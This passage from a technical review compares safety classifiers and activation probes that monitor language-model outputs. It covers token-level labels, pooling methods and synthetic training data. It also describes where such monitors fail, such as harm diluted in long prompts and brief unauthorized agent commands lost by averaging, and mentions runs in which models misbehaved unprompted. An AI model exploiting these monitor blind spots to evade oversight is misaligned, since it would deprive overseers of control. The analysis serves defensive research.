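The judge is needed because rollouts, as in mathematics, measure how a text is likely to continue rather than what it already contains. After an opening such as "Here is how to break into the account", most continuations may be harmful even though the text contains no instructions yet.

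Sampling noise adds to the problem, because a rule that takes the first success tends to set the boundary too early unless the judge rejects it. Suppose the developers used eight continuations per token, so that seven would have to be unsafe to meet the 85% threshold. A prefix with a true unsafe rate of 60% would pass about 11% of the time. In a row of 20 such prefixes, at least one would pass about 89% of the time if the samples were independent. The Qwen Team chose that threshold because it agreed well with human annotations in pilot experiments.

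Giving every later token the same label makes sense for a streaming filter, which checks at each token whether harmful content has appeared so far. It would be wrong for a task in which an agent can repair its mistake. The trained classifier flags a response only when two consecutive tokens score as unsafe or controversial, which is much less smoothing than the 16 tokens in Anthropic's probe.

With 4 billion parameters, the streaming classifier, which judges partial text, had an average F1 of 81.8 on whole English responses, slightly below the 83.7 of the version that reads complete responses. Both averages are somewhat inflated because the Qwen Team scored each test set under a strict and a loose definition of harm and kept the better result.

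### Token labels from word classes

Li and colleagues used a much simpler rule to make token labels for FineHarm, a collection of about 29,000 responses. A language model splits each response into sentences and labels each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, every noun, verb and adjective counts as harmful, while words such as "the" and "of" count as harmless. About a third of the words in harmful responses are labeled harmful.

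Li and colleagues chose this rule after trying two others. One marked words to which an uncensored model assigned much higher probability than its safety-trained counterpart did. The other prompted a language model to make a response harmless by deleting as few words as possible. They read both sets of labels and judged neither reliable. A monitor trained on the word-class labels also classified whole responses best, with an F1 of 97.9, against 92.8 for the deletion method and 89.9 for the model comparison.

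The classifier's performance doesn't show that the word labels are right. In a sentence telling a hacker to find the victim's email address, the rule marks "email" as harmful, as it would almost any other noun. The classifier can still perform well if it learns which sentences are harmful, because the labels within those sentences follow a regular pattern based on word class.

The monitor also learns from response labels. An extra term in its loss penalises it for predicting that a response is harmful without giving any token a high score. In use, it stops a response after four tokens have scored above a threshold. Li and colleagues report that it needs only 18% of a response on average and does about as well as classifiers that process the whole response.

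However, a monitor can stop a response early without finding the harmful words. The monitor also reads the user's prompt, and 98.8% of the harmful responses in FineHarm followed a harmful prompt. A rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt, without reading the response, would be right 78% of the time. Nearly all its errors would be harmless responses to harmful prompts. Many of these are probably refusals, which a classifier can often recognise from the first few words. The monitor scores well above 78%, so it does use the response, but it could reach those scores without locating the harmful words.

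### Checks against marked text

NExT-Guard, described earlier, is a third approach. It needs no token labels for training because it uses a language model's internal features at every token. For testing, Fang and colleagues did use human marks on 300 responses.

The Qwen Team ran a larger check, but by sentence, because annotators seldom agreed on the exact token. The annotators marked the first sentence in which a response became unsafe or controversial, and the classifier's first flag fell inside that sentence in about 86% of 813 responses. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that training on token labels generated by a model can produce a classifier that locates harm.

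The 86% probably overstates how well the classifier would do on ordinary harmful responses, because the Qwen Team removed the ones annotators disagreed on. The figure is also hard to interpret without a simple baseline. If many of the responses became harmful in their first sentence, a classifier that flagged everything immediately would score well too. And since the test responses all contained a marked sentence, the figure doesn't measure false alarms on harmless text.

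Detection was harder when responses included the model's reasoning, which is informal and often long. On 569 such samples, the classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Since 128 tokens span several sentences, this is a much looser standard than finding the right sentence.

The check also doesn't show how much the pseudo-labels contributed. To find out, the developers would have to train the same network on response labels alone, with weighted losses like Anthropic's, and compare where in a response each version first raises a flag.

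### Why studies disagree about pooling

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about which pooling method works best. In an August 2026 audit of probes on texts under 512 tokens, scoring only the last token gave an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for max pooling and 0.853 for mean pooling. An October 2026 study found that attention pooling did worse than mean pooling until the researchers balanced the classes. In the Gemini study, attention pooling beat mean pooling on short prompts, but both failed on long ones.

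Length explains part of this. With the same design and training set, the attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs with a different language model, on public data sets where training and test texts came from the same source. Attention had a median AUROC of 0.983 there, slightly above MultiMax's 0.979. The hard maximum helped only when test prompts were much longer than training prompts.

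The long prompts also lowered the witness rate, because a harmful request of fixed size makes up a smaller share of a longer text. The Gemini results can't separate the effect of length from that of the lower witness rate. Researchers could separate them by lengthening some prompts with harmless code, which lowers the witness rate, and others with more harmful requests, which keeps it constant. If dilution is the cause, attention should fail mainly on the prompts lengthened with harmless code.

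Neither factor explains why last-token scoring works well on short texts. A more likely reason is that a language model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Mean pooling includes many tokens that come before the decisive evidence, and max pooling can pick up a misleading peak. None of the probes in the Gemini comparison used the last token alone, so it is unclear whether last-token scoring would keep its advantage when a million tokens of code follow the harmful request. It also suits finished texts better than streaming, which requires a score at every token, because training only on final tokens does not train a probe to judge prefixes.

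Class balance could explain the October result. Mean pooling has no weights to learn, but attention must learn which positions to weight, and under the standard assumption only positive examples contain positions that matter. With few positives, it may learn to weight accidental details. The Gemini training set had more attacks than harmless prompts, so attention had plenty of positives. Its lead over mean pooling on short prompts fits this explanation, but the lead is weak evidence. Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training procedure for larger probes, and their linear probe did much worse than a standard linear classifier on the public data sets.

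Class imbalance in the training data also shifts a classifier's decision boundary. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe training examples made its classifier more permissive, moving some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. Such a shift may affect two pooling methods differently even if they rank texts equally well. The methods would then differ at a fixed threshold but not in AUROC or after recalibration.

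Given these results, attention or last-token scoring is a reasonable start for short, complete texts with enough positive examples. Classifiers for long inputs need a local window or long training examples, and streaming classifiers need a loss that lets harmless prefixes score low.

### Failures missing from the training data

Developers trained all these classifiers on kinds of harm they had described in advance. Cunningham and colleagues generated training exchanges from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Security experts selected the short attack prompts for the Gemini study, and its multi-turn conversations are synthetic. The Qwen Team started from a list of categories such as violence, self-harm and copyright violation, and had language models write examples for each.

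Developers use synthetic failures because real ones are scarce. The Qwen Team notes that safety-trained models rarely produce unsafe responses, so it generated them with base models, which have not had that training. Li and colleagues used an uncensored model. This supplies thousands of positive examples, but if one model writes most of the unsafe responses and another writes most of the safe ones, a classifier can learn to recognise which model wrote a response. Adding harmless responses from the same base or uncensored model to the training data would help prevent this, just as clean runs from the same setting help with label copying.

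The Qwen Team guarded against a similar shortcut in prompts by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones worded the same way, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. Most of the labels came from votes among several Qwen models, and these combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a set labeled by people. That is good agreement for common kinds of harm, but if the models all miss some kind of harm, the classifier will probably miss it too.

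In FineHarm, only 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses followed a harmless prompt. Li and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data for testing, which would include about 16 of these. Missing all 16 would lower a monitor's recall on harmful responses by only about 1.2 percentage points. All 160 are harmful text rather than actions by an agent that exceeds its permissions.

A classifier that checks only user prompts can't detect a model's unauthorized actions when the request itself is harmless. An output classifier might, but whether a command is unauthorized often depends on what the user allowed earlier, and rules about dangerous topics give little help in judging that. The command may also take up only a few tokens, so a filter designed for sustained harmful text could miss it by averaging over the whole output.

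None of these studies tests its classifier on runs in which a model misbehaved without being asked. The seven runs Anthropic found and the ten AISI counted would make a very small test set. Even if a classifier flagged all 17, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to about 80%. The real uncertainty would be larger because several of the runs belong to the same incident.
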